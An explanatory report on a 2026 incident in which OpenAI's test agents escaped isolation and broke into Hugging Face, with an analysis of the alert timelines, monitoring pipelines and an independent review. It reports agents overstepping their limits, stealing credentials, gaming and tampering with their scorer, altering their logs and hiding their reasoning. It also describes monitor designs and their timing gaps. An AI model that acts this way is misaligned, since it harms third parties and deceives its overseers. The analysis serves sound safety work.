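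According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" and only later concluded that the models had turned to forbidden methods because their tasks were too hard.

Most of the delay therefore came from misunderstanding the alarms, not from slow reactions. Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI interrupted its tests in July and then restarted them. Unclear authority may also have contributed, though it is harder to tell how much. The on-call staff "advised" against a stop, and OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests this wasn't clear enough before.

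### Five and a half hours on a Sunday

The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security software that had raised the alarm. They also took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. At 17:34, an agent completed its assigned exercise.

Under a new OpenAI rule, staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If it had met both targets in this case, staff would have paused the activity by about 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

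The rule might not have helped on 27 June. Responders had traced that day's alert to an approved exercise, so they could have marked it a false positive within half an hour. To close this gap, OpenAI would have to say whether an alarm counts as false when the activity is real but the responder thinks it is harmless. Someone would also have to class the alert as severe in the first place.

The decision to stop also did not take effect everywhere at once. OpenAI had fully blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family most responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It is now building tools that can halt every test of a given kind across the company, which would give its responders more of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

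### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* replays 17,613 recorded actions, beginning at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and ending on 13 July. The agents took an action every 20 to 25 seconds on average, and the pace was fastest on 11 July. The earliest actions were on another company's system, before the agents reached Hugging Face.

A person can follow a machine at that pace for a while, but reading the whole record at 30 seconds an action would take 147 hours, so Hugging Face gave the job to software. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a language model sorting through its security records had first drawn attention to the break-in, by connecting several signals that might have looked like noise on their own. Other AI agents then worked through the log. They reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords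 and keys the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The investigators first tried commercial models from outside providers, but safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The company advises other firms to choose and test such a model before they need one.

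Hugging Face was slower to get a person involved. OpenAI's timeline puts the first theft of Hugging Face's credentials at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and the agents' first commands on its servers at 16:07, eleven and a half hours later. A responder called in that morning would have had time to act. Hugging Face says it detected the intrusion sometime during the week that began on 13 July, and that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend". It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

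OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also came on Saturdays and Sundays. The dates may be a coincidence, but a company that runs agents through the weekend needs people who can stop them then.

### Would more monitoring have prevented the break-in?

OpenAI had monitors that checked a model's reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly on its own staff's coding agents. They weren't running on the July tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

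After the incident, OpenAI tested auto-review on some of the recorded runs. Auto-review is a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex and works much like Anthropic's auto mode. OpenAI says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

OpenAI ran this preliminary test itself, when it already knew which runs had gone wrong. To judge auto-review, we would also need to know how often it flags harmless actions during a hacking exercise. OpenAI reports that another of its safeguards, which screens for dangerous cybersecurity work, would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Those could include legitimate answers, since the exercise is to write an attack. A useful monitor for such exercises has to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

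In October OpenAI replayed the July incident with its improved monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI as saying that responders could have intervened "well before our models were able to access external services".

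OpenAI's August timeline seems to conflict with that claim. An agent reached a public website about 76 hours before the first theft from Hugging Face, and agents were running code in an application on another company's cloud about 44 hours before the theft. If the alert came a little over 30 hours before the theft, it followed both events. OpenAI may count the escape from a later step, or use a narrower meaning of "external services". The alert would still have left a full day to protect Hugging Face.

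A replay can show that the software would have raised an alarm, but not what people would have done about it. OpenAI's staff had two weeks to respond after the alert of 27 June, and they decided that the run could continue.

A preset limit on the length of each attempt might have prevented much of the trouble without any alarm. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. They made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. Ending each attempt sooner would have left them less time to look for ways to cheat, but it would also have weakened the test, because OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do with a great deal of time.

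### The independent review

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

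OpenAI says that the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many agents had impossible exercises, and copying an answer would not have helped if the scorer also checked how they had found it. This difference matters for monitor design because a monitor that looks only for stolen answers could miss an agent that is tampering with the system that judges it.

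The two accounts also differ on whether the agents falsified their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers or monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors read a separate log, but if the monitors read the same transcripts, some of their evidence was false.

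The agents altered their records because they expected the scorer to read these and disqualify cheats. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI hadn't built that check. So agents may try to deceive a monitor just because they believe it exists. The agents were much less guarded in their reasoning, where they recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, and they joined in anyway. This supports OpenAI's decision to monitor reasoning as well as actions.

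Activity fell after many runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were attacking anyone, so it couldn't have stopped the attacks deliberately.

The review has its own limits. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They had too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The review also did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts, so the account of what responders saw and decided still comes mainly from OpenAI. The company says that CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, helped validate its key findings.

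Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI had another escape within a month.

### The breach of 20 September

Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes an August statement in which OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. The pause applied to the newest models intended for release and covered their reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

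On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to stop the agents came eleven and a half days after they first reached the internet following the server's repair.

The alarm didn't stop the training run by itself. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says the team investigated while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and resumed it on 1 October, 11 days after the breach. People therefore seem to have made the decision to stop, although it isn't clear from the reports who they were.

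Better monitors partly explain the faster response, but this alarm was also easier to understand. The model was using the internet without permission, so a responder didn't have to judge whether the behaviour was normal for the exercise. In June, by contrast, agents were scanning a network during a hacking test. After July, OpenAI's staff also had strong reason to take an escape seriously. One case is not enough to separate these explanations.

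### Who receives the alert now

OpenAI described its new system on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains the steps:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms, and also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity they clear.
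2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. Advanced training runs and OpenAI's own coding agents skip the classifiers and start here.
3. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read older transcripts, look up the purpose of a test and run code to examine the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside records, then decides whether to call a person.

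Comparing transcripts with network logs is a sensible response to the altered records, because an agent would have to falsify both. The investigating agents also take over much of the interpretation that people got wrong in June, but they could make the same mistake by looking up a test's purpose and deciding that a network scan is part of the test. OpenAI could check for this by planting real escapes among approved hacking exercises and counting how many the investigating agents dismiss.

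High-priority alerts usually reach people within 15 minutes, and OpenAI is moving towards checking advanced training runs at least every 30 minutes. An agent that misbehaves just after a check could therefore act for about 45 minutes before anyone knows, enough time for around 120 actions at the average rate in Hugging Face's log. Some critical alerts now pause the work automatically while people investigate, which matters most when an action could do permanent harm.

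OpenAI doesn't reduce a model's reward when a monitor catches it cheating in training. A model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide that reasoning and continue the misconduct, which OpenAI says it has seen agents do. Leaving the reward alone keeps the monitor's evidence more reliable, but the model may still earn a reward for cheating and do it more often. Someone then has to fix the exercise or change the training. OpenAI later found that probing of its computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the July attack. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), monitors' flags help the company decide whether to continue or change a training run.

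OpenAI has adapted the system for some customers who use its most capable models, but it doesn't routinely send those customers' alerts to its own staff. Where the product allows it, the software can pause a conversation and show the user what it found. Business customers can also have alerts sent to their own security teams. A firm that leaves agents running over a weekend therefore has to decide who will answer alerts then, and whether that person may stop the work without asking anyone.
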